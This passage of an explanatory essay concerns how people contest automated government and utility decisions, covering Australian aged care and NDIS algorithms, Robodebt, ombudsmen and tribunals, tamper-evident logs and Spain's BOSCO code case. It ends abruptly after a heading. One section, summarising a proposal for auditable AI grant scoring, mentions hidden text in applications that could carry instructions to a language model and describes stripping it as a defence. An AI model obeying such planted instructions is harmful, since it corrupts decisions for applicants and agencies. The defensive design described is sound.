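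iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the department had received 834 requests for internal review. Aged Care Guide gives the outcome of 541: reviewers affirmed 92 decisions, changed 132 and found that 102 requests had no legal standing, while people withdrew the other 215. Reviewers changed 59 per cent of the decisions they ruled on, which is reason for concern about the original decisions. But almost three in five of the 541 requests ended without a ruling. A new assessment is not a quick remedy either. *Aged care single assessment system*, a report by the national auditor, ANAO, says that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025 and that the average wait was 53.5 days.

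### The government's case for the algorithm

The government's main argument is consistency, and it is a serious one. Funding is limited, and a standard calculation gives two people with the same needs the same level wherever they live. If assessors could override it freely, people with a generous assessor or a persistent family would get more help, and others would wait longer. The department could deal with much of this by requiring written reasons for each override and comparing how often assessors override. If one assessor overrides 30 per cent of results when colleagues override 3 per cent, the department should discuss the difference with that assessor, who may still be right.

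The minister, Sam Rae, has also told parliament that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" but relies on it (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). This is accurate, but it is the kind of reassurance Green warns about, because an assessor who only supplies the answers cannot correct the result.

The two sides also disagree about testing. Aged Care Guide reports evidence given to the Senate that nobody trialled the algorithm before the rollout. The department cites 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 completed assessments that informed changes to the algorithm. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose findings appear in EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and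 earlier legislation.

The Ombudsman concluded in October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The investigation did not establish how often the algorithm gets a level wrong, so nobody outside the department can tell how many cases overrides would affect. The Ombudsman nevertheless recommended a law allowing officials to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests.

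The department only "noted" this recommendation. It plans a narrower route for exceptional circumstances, which should open in January 2027. An independent review of the algorithms should report in the first half of that year. The Senate has passed a bill requiring the tool to support assessors' professional judgement, not replace it, but the bill had yet to pass the lower house when iTnews reported on it. Yesil (2026) reports in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* that a Senate committee was still calling for the change in late November.

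### Disability insurance and the two bills of 2026

The critics' description fits disability support better. The Justice and Equity Centre's *NDIS Insights 2024-25* (2025) explains the 2024 changes to the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled people's support. Someone who disagrees with a needs assessment can ask for a replacement, and the agency or a reviewer decides whether one is appropriate. This lets the reviewer send the case back for another assessment, but not decide what the person needs.

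In 2026 the government went further. The Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) lists automated decision-making among the things the bill would permit. According to iTnews, this includes "evaluative determinations", which the bill's explanatory memorandum defines as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. A program exercises discretion only in the sense that someone has decided beforehand how it will treat each kind of case.

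In an article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), former human rights commissioner Edward Santow and Sarah Sacher accept that simple calculations are safe to automate, but object to automating decisions about what support a person needs, which have no single right answer. They say the bill removed the usual internal review by a more senior officer for automated decisions and instead let the agency's chief executive step in at will. They point out that immigration officials use such override powers only in highly exceptional cases. In a submission in May, the Human Technology Institute (2026), where both work, had already warned of "hidden limitations" on internal and external review.

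If the final Act keeps that arrangement, a disabled person will have a weaker right to review because a program made the decision. But in the government's own AI guidance, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Contestability* tells agencies that using AI should not limit the review rights that apply to human decisions.

The government's case rests largely on cost. SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law, but advocates say cuts will cause* (2026) reports that the May budget forecast savings of A$37.8 billion over four years from the wider reforms. The government has also described automation as a way to handle routine, low-value claims that meet clearly defined criteria. That would be a good use of automation, but a narrower law would have allowed it.

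Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026, and it became law the next day, according to the scheme's website (NDIS, 2026). The website listed two changes as already in effect, neither of which concerned automation. Santow and Sacher described the bill as it stood in June, so anyone advising a participant should check the review provisions in the Act as passed.

On 7 September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a private member's bill on automated decisions across the whole federal government. Its main elements, set out in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), are disclosure of where agencies use automated decisions, human oversight and override for high-risk ones, and a fast right to review. Chaney criticises the government's aged care remedy because it covers only "clearly incorrect" cases and does not apply to other agencies. She also cites her own survey, in which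 over 80 per cent of respondents were uncomfortable with automated government decisions, but the respondents came from her constituency.

Disclosing the use of automation may be the most useful part of the review process, because people are unlikely to ask for a human reviewer if they assume that a human made the decision. iTnews reports that when the federal information commissioner's office examined the websites of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions, only four disclosed that they did so.

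Bills of this kind seldom become law without government support. The government has asked the Attorney-General to develop its own framework, which a royal commission recommended in 2023 after the Robodebt scandal, but has not yet legislated one.

### How many reviewers an operator needs

A reviewer with full powers is of little use if each case gets two minutes. Suppose an operator issues 100,000 adverse decisions a month, people contest 10 per cent of them, a proper review takes 45 minutes, and each reviewer has 125 working hours a month after leave, training and meetings:

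100,000 × 10% = 10,000 reviews

10,000 × 45 minutes = 7,500 hours

7,500 ÷ 125 = 60 reviewers

If an hour of a reviewer's time costs €50, the reviews cost €375,000 a month, or €3.75 for every adverse decision. An operator should include this in the price of automation before it starts, so that it knows whether it can afford the reviews. It would be much cheaper to spend only ten seconds on each case, as the employee who approves meter switches for Brandt's supplier does. One person could then get through all 10,000 cases in 28 hours.

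Sixty reviewers is a minimum. With 55, the operator could finish about 9,170 cases a month, and the backlog would grow by about 830. After 11 months the queue would contain a full month's work, so a new case that waited its turn would miss the one-month limit. Even with 60, a single month of 15,000 requests would leave 5,000 cases that the team could never clear. With 72, it would leave 3,000, which the team could clear in six weeks.

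Urgent cases need their own small team. If 5 per cent of requests are urgent, 25 will arrive each working day. Reviewing them takes nearly 19 hours of work, which three reviewers can finish the same day.

The share of people who object is the hardest number to predict. In Michigan, people appealed about one in 14 fraud findings, but many others never saw the notice. That rate would require only 43 reviewers here. An operator that writes clearer notices should expect more objections from people with a good case and perhaps fewer from people who were merely confused.

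During the Child Benefit suspensions, HMRC received more than 22,500 calls about fewer than 24,000 enquiries. If people objected at that rate in this example, the operator would need more than 560 reviewers. It could not recruit and train them in time, so while it found out what was wrong, it would have to stop the program and restore what it had taken.

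## Outside appeals and the correction of every affected case

Even with enough time and the right records, a reviewer at Lena Brandt's supplier could still refuse to cancel her debt. She would then need to appeal to someone who does not work for the supplier. An ombudsman, a tribunal or a court can overrule an operator, but each usually looks at one case, and the same fault may have affected thousands of people who never complained.

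### Replacing a decision or testing whether it was lawful

In merits review, an outside body makes the decision again. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) describes how Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal does this. The tribunal reconsiders the facts, the law and any use of discretion, and substitutes what it thinks is the "correct or preferable" decision. It normally follows lawful government policy unless there are strong reasons in the individual case not to.

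In judicial review, a court decides only whether the operator acted lawfully. If the operator had no power to make the decision, followed an unfair procedure or reasoned irrationally, the court can cancel the decision. It then usually sends the case back to the operator, which may lawfully reach the same result.

Suppose an official refuses a disability payment after reading two contradictory medical reports. A tribunal can grant the payment if it finds the other report more convincing, but a court probably cannot, because a reasonable official could have believed either doctor. The same limit applied in the High Court's eVisa ruling, where the judge accepted that people suffered real hardship but still upheld the policy. However, if a court finds a method unlawful, the operator can no longer defend using it on anyone, whereas a tribunal's ruling normally settles only the case in front of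 it.

The table compares the usual position. Details vary by country and by statute.

| | Ombudsman | Tribunal | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Separate from the operator, though the industry may fund it | Independent by law, though the government often appoints its members | Strongest |
| Cost to the person | Free | Free or cheap, and a lawyer is optional | High, and the loser may have to pay the other side's lawyers |
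| Speed | Weeks to months | Months | Months to years, but urgent orders can take days |
| Access to technical evidence | Can ask for the operator's file, but seldom examines software | Can usually demand documents, but hearings are short | Can order disclosure and hear experts, if someone pays for them |
| Power to suspend the decision | Usually has to ask the operator | Only if its statute allows | Yes, by a temporary order |
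| Power to order wider change | Recommends changes or alerts a regulator | Usually none beyond the case | Can declare a method unlawful |

An ombudsman is the best choice for most disputes like Brandt's, which depend on a simple fact and involve a small sum. A court is the best place to challenge the method itself, but few people can afford to sue over €140. None of the three routes can reliably restore power the same night, so a household still depends on the operator's fallback.

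### Energy complaints in Britain

British customers can take a dispute with their energy supplier to the Energy Ombudsman, which is run by a non-profit organisation. When the government reviewed this route, customers had to give the supplier eight weeks to resolve a complaint, and the ombudsman then aimed to decide 95 per cent of cases within a further six weeks. The UK government's *Fairer, faster redress in the energy market* (2026), published in June, sets out a plan to cut these periods to six weeks and four, which would reduce the longest normal wait from 14 weeks to ten. Ofgem and the ombudsman can make these changes without legislation, and the government expects them to do so before its Energy Independence Bill becomes law.

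Ministers had first proposed to give suppliers only four weeks. Suppliers objected that customers would go to the ombudsman while staff were still investigating. By the suppliers' own figures, they resolve about 80 per cent of household complaints within four weeks, 22 per cent of the remainder by week six, and 24 per cent of what is then left by week eight. Out of 100 complaints:

100 × 0.20 = 20 still open after four weeks

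20 × 0.78 = 15.6 after six weeks

15.6 × 0.76 = 11.9 after eight weeks

The new limit would therefore let about 16 customers in every 100 go to the ombudsman, compared with 12 now. That increase is close to the government's illustrative 30 per cent rise in disputes, which it estimates would cost suppliers £17 million, or roughly £750 a dispute. On these figures, suppliers make little progress after the first month, which weakens their case for keeping the eight weeks.

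Customers who win their case do not always get a quick remedy. In 2025, 11 per cent of the ombudsman's remedies were carried out late or were still outstanding, although the ombudsman had agreed to an extension in just under half of these cases. Suppliers blamed impractical rulings and outside contractors, but the government found that impractical rulings did not explain the failures. It plans to let the ombudsman order extra compensation when a supplier is late, and to make it clearer how customers can enforce a ruling in court. Both changes need legislation.

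The plan has no faster track for urgent cases, because the government thought exceptions would confuse customers and start arguments about who qualified. A single ten-week limit is simpler, but it is too long for a household whose power is off.

The government also dropped a proposal for the ombudsman to contact customers who had not asked for help, because suppliers would have had to share personal data without consent. Customers who do consent should have their details passed on automatically once a complaint reaches six weeks or deadlock. This will help people who are tired of filling in forms, but not those who have already given up. The consumer group Which? estimated that 1.2 million energy customers gave up in 2024 and were £166 million worse off, or about £138 each.

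The ombudsman and Ofgem are also writing a procedure for reporting systemic problems. If 50 households complain about a missing zero, the ombudsman can resolve their disputes, but Ofgem is better placed to make the supplier look for other households with the same error.

### How Robodebt turned a yearly income into a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is a clear example of outside appeals succeeding one by one while the fault remained. The Department of Human Services paid benefits through its Centrelink offices and calculated them from what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office held their income for the whole year. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, explains that the department spread the yearly figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what each person had declared. If the two differed, it wrote to the person to ask why.

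A simplified example shows the error. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. A woman earns $2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the tax year. She then leaves her job to study, claims the benefit for the other 13 and truthfully declares no income from work.

Averaged income: (13 × $2,000) ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

Benefit at that income: $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $200) = $100

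Supposed overpayment: 13 × ($500 − $100) = $5,200

She owes nothing, and both sets of data are correct. The mistake is assuming that she earned the same amount every fortnight.

Deanna Amato, whose court case ended the scheme, was in a similar position. She had worked full-time for half the tax year and then claimed a student payment. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, shows how common such cases were. Among people who had earnings while on benefits, fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments and about 5 per cent of those on the main unemployment payment had a stable income through the year. More than 80 per cent of those with a variable income had periods when it differed from their average by over $200 a fortnight. According to Carney, the department already held data that contradicted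 its assumption.

Averaging could have been a harmless way to choose which cases to investigate if the department had not stopped investigating most of them. Robodebt raised 20,000 debts a week, about as many as the department had raised in a year when it calculated them by hand.

The department also left recipients to disprove the debt, although in law a creditor has to show that money is owed. The lawyer Joel Townsend, quoted in LSJ, said the scheme shifted that burden from Centrelink to social security recipients. They needed evidence of their earnings in each fortnight, and someone whose former employer had closed might have none. As in Michigan, officials treated the lack of an answer as if it were evidence. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that even after the scheme ended, debt letters gave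 little information about why or how a person had come to owe money.

### Why about 210 tribunal rulings did not stop it

In 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which then carried out merits review, began to rule that averaging could not prove a debt. Carney counts about 210 such rulings. The department accepted the result in each case and never appealed.

The department had a strong reason not to appeal. The tribunal heard first-stage welfare cases in private and did not publish its reasons. An appeal to the second stage would have made the hearing and ruling public, and a defeat would have been much harder to confine to one person's case. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the later public inquiry's conclusion that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023)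 reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted she had never read a significant 2017 ruling against the debts.

Conceding these cases also cost the government little. It eventually repaid or cancelled $1.751 billion across 794,000 debts, an average of about $2,200 each. At that average, losing 210 cases would have cost it about $460,000, less than 0.03 per cent of the total.

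Carney calculates that only about one in 2,000 of the faulty decisions, or about 400 cases, reached the tribunal. People first had to ask the original decision-maker to reconsider, a step that the department required but the law did not, and then apply to a review officer. The department also often delayed or refused to make a formal final decision, and people could not appeal without one. Nobody knows how many people gave up during the internal reviews, because the department never marked which files were Robodebt cases.

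Other safeguards also failed. Carney reports that the inquiry found a culture of "keeping in with government", in which the Commonwealth Ombudsman left strong powers unused and kept doubts about the scheme's legality out of its reports. The scheme ended only when Amato took the government to the Federal Court in 2019 and the government admitted that her debt was unlawful. The court made its order on 27 November that year.

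An operator that thinks a tribunal ruling is wrong can appeal and get an authoritative answer. A sensible rule would give it 28 days after a tribunal rejects its method either to appeal or to stop using the method on anyone. This would address officials' one reasonable argument against rebuilding a system after every defeat, which was that tribunal members can reach different conclusions and an operator might adopt one member's mistake. The department responsible for benefits had long complained that tribunal rulings were inconsistent.

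Australia has since closed part of this gap. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which opened in 2024, can publish important welfare rulings and send significant cases to a senior panel, whose decisions other members must take into account. Its president must tell ministers about systemic problems, and a department has three months to report what it has done about a problem the president refers.

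The first referral concerned how officials had assigned wages to particular benefit fortnights. The Administrative Review Council, a supervisory body the government had revived, declined to open an inquiry, but the department had already paused the recovery of affected debts. In Britain, by contrast, after similar findings, the government refused to redesign Universal Credit, its main working-age benefit, because it considered this too expensive.

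Robodebt ended because averaging was unlawful. Carney raises the possibility that Parliament might have authorised it. The sums would then have been just as wrong, but a court would have had much less reason to intervene, and the tribunal would have gone on correcting one case in 2,000.

### What the Royal Commission recommended

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the public inquiry into what went wrong, addressed automated decisions in two of its recommendations.

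Recommendation 17.1 asks the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. Where an agency automates decisions, people should have a clear path to review, the agency's website should explain in plain language how the process works, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms.

Recommendation 17.2 is to consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decision-making. The body would assess its technical quality and whether it is fair, unbiased and easy to use.

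The second recommendation deals more directly with the failure in Robodebt, because an auditor can examine a method without waiting for someone to appeal. An expert who had seen the averaging rule in 2015 could have found the error with the arithmetic above.

Both recommendations say only that the government should "consider" acting. *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says the Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle. The commission's website gives the total as 57, probably because it includes a closing proposal, which the government rejected, to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents.

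The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), a consultation paper, found 46 Acts that authorise automated decisions, with inconsistent safeguards. It deferred the question of an auditor until the new framework was more developed. Carney criticises the paper for neglecting how anyone would monitor or enforce that framework. In July 2026, the government again promised to develop a framework. A narrower change will require privacy policies to disclose, from 10 December 2026, the use of automated decisions that significantly affect people. Carney notes that the policies need not reveal how the systems work.

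### Refunds and settlements

Robodebt has cost the government about $2.4 billion in refunds, cancelled debts and settlements.

| Stage | Amount | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Debts repaid or cancelled | $1.751 billion | 526,000 people with 794,000 debts |
| First class action settlement, 2021 | $112 million | Members of the class action |
| Second settlement, approved June 2026 | $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation | About 125,000 registered claimants |

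The second settlement exists because the first did not account for what the Royal Commission later uncovered. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), the Federal Court approved it on 23 June. The compensation averages $3,800 a person, though individual amounts may differ. SBS News also reports harms that no refund can put right: the scheme drove some people into extreme debt, and others went without food or died by suicide.

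Compensation can do harm if another program counts it as income and cuts the person's benefits. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* announced that the payments would not count. The parliamentary tracker OPAX, in *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), records that a bill to exempt them from certain rules passed in September, although an income tax exemption needs separate legislation. The law firm administering the settlement expected to start paying before the end of 2026. Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reports that the company that financed the case has appealed over its own share.

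Fewer than one in four of the 526,000 people with a false debt are registered claimants. Some of the others may not qualify, but a scheme that requires people to register will miss some who have moved, died or stopped opening letters from the government.

### What reversal rates say about everyone else

The people who appeal are not a random sample of those affected by an operator's decisions. If an outside body overturns most of the decisions it hears, it therefore doesn't follow that most of the operator's decisions are wrong, as critics often conclude. Nor does a small number of appeals show that nearly everyone is satisfied, as operators reply.

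Let e be the share of all decisions that are wrong, w the share of wrong decisions that people appeal, and c the share of correct decisions that people appeal. If the tribunal always gets the answer right, then

reversal rate = (e × w) ÷ (e × w + (1 − e) × c)

If 10 per cent of 10,000 decisions are wrong, and people appeal 20 per cent of the wrong decisions and 1 per cent of the correct ones, the tribunal receives 200 justified appeals and 90 unjustified ones. If it decides every appeal correctly, it reverses 69 per cent of the decisions appealed.

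A second operator might get half of its 10,000 decisions wrong but send letters so confusing that people appeal only 4.5 per cent of the wrong decisions and 2 per cent of the correct ones. The tribunal would hear 225 appeals against wrong decisions and 100 against correct ones, and would again reverse 69 per cent. The tribunal's statistics alone would show almost no difference between the two operators, although the second makes five times as many mistakes.

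In the first example, the appeals show that at least 200 of the 10,000 decisions were wrong and at least 90 were right. Without further evidence, the error rate could be anything from 2 to 99 per cent. In *Mathews*, the American disability benefit case, using the reversal rate of 3.3 per cent across all decisions as an error rate means assuming that everyone who did not appeal had received the right answer.

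Michigan tested that assumption by accident when its agency re-examined the fraud findings that nobody had appealed and reversed 70 per cent of them. All 794,000 Robodebt debts lacked a legal basis, but the tribunal made only 210 rulings, equal to 0.03 per cent of the number of debts.

A high reversal rate is still a good reason to investigate, especially when the tribunal gives the same reason each time. It can also overstate the operator's mistakes, because some people win with evidence that the operator could not have had. Finding the error rate for everyone requires drawing a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed and having independent reviewers decide them again. If they find 30 errors in 300 cases, the true rate is probably between 7 and 14 per cent.

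### Correcting every case

Once an operator knows that one case went wrong because of a fault in its method, data or software, it should assume that there are others. The correction has seven steps:

1. Freeze enforcement in every case that the fault may have touched.
2. Define the fault precisely enough to search for it.
3. Query the records for everyone exposed.
4. Reverse the wrong decisions without requiring a claim.
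5. Notify every body that relied on them.
6. Compensate people for their losses.
7. Report the results publicly.

The freeze has to come before the operator fully understands the problem, because each week of debt collection creates more harm to repair. It should also cover private debt collectors and pending court claims. The Royal Commission recommended that staff not start or continue recovering a debt while someone is disputing it, unless a law expressly allows them to. A systemic fault is a good reason to extend that protection to people who have not yet disputed a debt.

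The supplier should define the fault as a condition that engineers can search for, such as "Since the January update, the program has dropped the first digit of any payment reference that begins with zero", rather than as a single result, such as "Lena Brandt's payment went missing". The supplier should then test the definition on the complaints it already has and on a random sample of payments outside the definition. If the search misses a complaint, either the definition is too narrow or there is a second fault.

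Suppose the search finds 4,000 payments with such a reference. In 3,100 of them, the shortened number matched no account, and staff corrected the payment by hand. The other 900 went to strangers' accounts, and in 250 of these cases the supplier then switched a meter or reported a debt. The supplier must therefore correct 900 ledgers and reverse 250 adverse decisions, although the first complaint concerned only one case.

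The correction can also lead to new decisions against other customers. Brandt's €140 is in the account of another customer, who may have stopped paying because the account was in credit. If the supplier takes the money back overnight, it could cut off a second household. The operator should credit Brandt immediately from its own funds, then warn the other customer and agree on how long they have to repay it.

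Operators should not make people apply for the reversal, since the operator already has their names and they often do not trust it. British public bodies took this approach when police offered refunds to wrongly fined drivers, HMRC reinstated Child Benefit after its payroll check, and Parliament quashed Horizon convictions by statute. A claims process is still useful for losses the operator cannot see, such as a lost flat, but it should supplement the automatic refund, and its time limit should run from the day the operator tells the person about the fault.

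The later corrections in each decision record should show who received the wrong information. In Brandt's case, this was the credit reference agency and the landlord, who got it through the agency. The operator should send them the correction directly and ask for confirmation, because giving Brandt a letter to show people would leave her to repair the supplier's mistake. The operator should also ask the agency who has looked at the entry, so that it can contact them.

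Paying everyone affected a fixed amount in compensation, and letting people with larger losses claim individually, is usually faster than assessing every case. Interest on the money is the minimum. If people have to ask first and prove their distress, few will get anything, as happened with Child Benefit.

The public report should include how many people were exposed to the fault, how many wrong decisions the operator reversed, how many people it could not find and how long the work took. Without the number exposed, readers cannot tell whether 5,000 refunds mean the work is nearly finished or has barely begun.

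### When the records are missing

The procedure depends on records that the operator may not have. Staff preparing evidence for the Royal Commission could not search the tribunal's files for Robodebt cases, because nobody had tagged them. According to Carney, they went through the debt files by hand, looking for long runs of identical fortnightly earnings, which few real recipients had. This took a lot of time, and doing the same for internal reviews was not feasible.

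An operator that has lost its records should look for other traces of the fault before giving up. A bank may still have a record of the payment, and an old backup may show which software version was running. The operator should also ask affected people for evidence, but not treat a missing payslip as proof that the decision was right. The operator controlled the records, so it should bear the consequences of losing them.

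When the disputed decisions involve money, refunding everyone is often cheaper than investigating each case. Suppose an operator has lost the records for 1,000 penalties of $2,000 each, and 60 per cent of similar penalties with surviving records were wrong. Refunding everyone would cost $2 million, of which $800,000 would go to people who probably deserved the penalty. At $900 a case, investigating all 1,000 would cost $900,000 to save at most $800,000, and 600 people would wait longer for their money. Refunding nobody would deprive those 600 people of $1.2 million.

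If only 5 per cent of the decisions were wrong, a general refund would give $1.9 million to people who were not entitled to it, so the operator should investigate instead. It should still pause collection during the investigation and write to all 1,000 people to explain what it knows and what it has lost.

Some decisions protect other people, so the operator cannot safely reverse them in bulk. If a licensing authority loses the records behind 1,000 driving bans for medical reasons, restoring every licence could put someone with uncontrolled seizures back on the road. The authority should offer each driver a new medical examination at its own expense, starting with those who need to drive for work, and decide each case on the new evidence.

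## Proving in a dispute what the system did

Even when the records survive, usually only the operator has controlled them. When Lena Brandt's supplier sues her for €140, its evidence is a statement from the same system that misplaced her payment. She needs to know whether anyone has changed the records since March and whether an expert can examine the software. She also needs to know whether she has to prove that the software failed or the supplier has to prove that it worked.

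### How a hash chain exposes a changed record

A hash function turns any text into a short code called a hash. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. With a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody has a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. A hash chain uses these properties to tie each entry in a log to the one before it:

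hₙ = H(rₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function, rₙ is the text of record n, hₙ₋₁ is the hash of the previous entry, and ‖ means joining the two before hashing.

The supplier's log of Brandt's case might have three entries. The hashes here are invented and have four characters instead of the usual 64 for SHA-256.

| Record | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 March: program switches meter to prepayment | 0000 | 7c1e |
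| 2 | 3 April: customer objects by telephone | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | 5 May: supplier rejects objection as late | b940 | 2fd8 |

An employee who wants the rejection to look justified might change the date in record 2 to 29 April, the day after the deadline. Anyone who recalculates the hash of record 2 would then get e35a, but record 3 would still contain b940. The mismatch shows that someone altered record 2 after the system wrote record 3.

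The employee could hide the mismatch by copying e35a into record 3. That would change record 3's own hash, say to 91c6, and in a longer log every later entry would need a new hash too. A program can recalculate them all in seconds. The log would then be consistent again, and only someone who had kept the old hash, 2fd8, could tell that the log had changed.

The supplier should therefore regularly send its latest hash, called a checkpoint, to a body it does not control, such as the regulator or the ombudsman. The recipient cannot read any customer's data from it. If the supplier sends checkpoints only at midnight, an employee can still rewrite the day's entries before then, so it should send them more often. The supplier could also text Brandt the hash of her entry as soon as she calls. She wouldn't need to understand it, because an adviser could check it for her later.

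### Merkle trees and trusted timestamps

Checking a chain from Brandt's entry to the next checkpoint means reading every record in between, and most of them are about other customers. A Merkle tree avoids this. The computer hashes each record separately, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root. For four records:

root = H(H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄))

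To prove that record 2 belongs to the tree, the supplier gives Brandt the record, h₁ and the combined hash of records 3 and 4. Her adviser recalculates the root and compares it with the one the regulator holds. Neither of them needs to see another customer's record. Even for a tree of 1,048,576 records (2²⁰), the proof needs only 20 extra hashes, or 640 bytes.

If a record can only be "approved" or "refused", anyone who has its hash can hash both words and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing it prevents this. It also makes deletion easier. When the retention period ends, the operator deletes the text and the random number but keeps the hash, so the rest of the tree can still be verified.

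A trusted timestamp proves that records existed by a certain time, but not when the events in them happened. To get one, the operator sends the root hash of its log to an independent authority, which adds the time and signs both. If a camera's clock is slow, the times in its log will be wrong even though the authority's timestamp is correct.

These methods also cannot show that an entry was true when it was made, or that the log is complete. The supplier's ledger credited Brandt's money to a stranger on 3 March, and a hash chain would preserve that error. If the employee who took Brandt's call had never recorded it, the chain would have no gap. Finding a false or missing entry requires a source outside the log, such as the bank's list of transfers or Brandt's telephone bill.

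### Proving which software ran

A hash chain protects records but does not prove which program produced them. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a way to prove this for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. An agency has a reason to keep the model and its scoring criteria secret, since applicants who knew them could tailor their applications to the model. But a rejected applicant may suspect that the agency used the wrong version of the model or changed the score afterwards.

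The proposal relies on a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that is isolated from the rest of the computer, so that even its operating system cannot read or alter what happens inside. It works as follows:

1. The agency hashes the application as submitted. It then strips out hidden text and other invisible content that could contain instructions to the model, records anything suspicious, and hashes the cleaned version.
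2. When the environment starts, the processor hashes the software loaded into it and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. This is remote attestation.
3. An auditor checks the signature and compares the software's hash with an approved list. The auditor also checks that the report answers a new random challenge, so that the agency cannot reuse an old one.
4. The model scores the application, and the environment signs a bundle containing both application hashes, the hash of the model and criteria, the time and the output.

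An applicant who appeals can then have the auditor confirm that the approved model processed the application and that nobody changed the score. If the provider had offered this method, it could also have revealed the unannounced model change that Simpson, Kozak and Doake found between March and April.

Bicakci notes that attestation does not prove that an evaluation is fair or correct. If the approved version has a bug, attestation will confirm that the version with the bug ran. An auditor who can match the hash but not read the criteria learns only that the agency used the criteria it had approved. Everyone also has to trust the processor's maker. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was done correctly without revealing its contents, would remove the need for that trust, but Bicakci considers it far too computationally demanding for large language models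 at present.

The case for secrecy is also much weaker outside grant evaluation. A household can't cheat by reading the eligibility rules for an electricity discount, because those rules are already public law.

### The errors in Spain's electricity discount

Spain's electricity discount, the *bono social*, goes to consumers whom the law classes as vulnerable. An electricity company enters an applicant's details in BOSCO, software run by the government, which returns one of three results: the applicant meets the conditions, does not meet them, or could not be checked.

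Existing recipients had to reapply by the end of 2018. According to *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026), by the free software campaign group FSFE, about 1.5 million were approved, compared with 2.4 million under the old scheme and an estimated 4.5 million who qualified. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) gives an earlier count of 1.1 million out of 5.5 million. Most of this gap may be unrelated to errors in the code. Civio itself blamed the software, but also a complicated application process and the lack of information about rejections.

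Civio found that BOSCO refused the discount to some widows who were entitled to it and required large families to give a form of consent that the rules did not call for. According to FSFE, the program automatically rejected one retired widow whose status qualified her even if her income was over the limit.

In 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specifications, test results, source code and any other documents that explained how it worked, but the ministry did not answer. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to hand over everything except the code, which the council considered protected by intellectual property law. *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo*, a commentary by the legal scholar Susana de la Sierra in El Derecho, notes that the council rejected the ministry's security arguments at that stage.

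The same arguments came up in court, where judges refused access in 2021 and again in April 2024, relying on a report by the government official whose unit ran BOSCO. He warned that attackers could study the code for unknown weaknesses and use them to reach tax records or data about disability and domestic violence. According to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024), he also wrote that someone might use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

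### Why the Supreme Court ordered release

On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court overturned both rulings (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*). It accepted that intellectual property and security are legitimate reasons to withhold information, but held that the authorities must weigh them against the public interest in each case. The lower court had not done so.

The court gave intellectual property little weight because the state had created BOSCO itself to carry out a public duty and was not competing in a market. It thought conditions could reduce the remaining risk. For example, Civio could promise to use the code only to check the program, or accept a duty of confidentiality.

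The court could not reopen the finding that disclosure carried security risks. But the state's own experts had said that releasing code makes the weaknesses of any program more serious, and if that were enough to refuse, nobody could ever obtain the code of a public program. The code contained no applicants' personal data, and outside scrutiny might also help people find and fix weaknesses. The court gave the example of Spain's Covid contact-tracing app, whose code the government had published.

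The benefits of access were unusually large in this case because BOSCO gives no reasons when it finds that someone does not qualify, and one mistake affects everyone in the same position. The court also pointed out that no independent authority was checking such programs. An explanation from the ministry of how BOSCO was supposed to work could not show whether the program followed the law.

Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* describes the judgment as covering any public algorithm that affects people's rights. That is right about transparency in general, but the court said only that transparency "may require, on occasion" access to source code. An agency that uses a commercial program, or whose fraud checks would stop working if people understood them, could still argue for a different result. Rejected applicants must still bring their own claims, which De la Sierra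 explains fall under consumer law because the electricity company takes the final step.

### A right to the code, but no code

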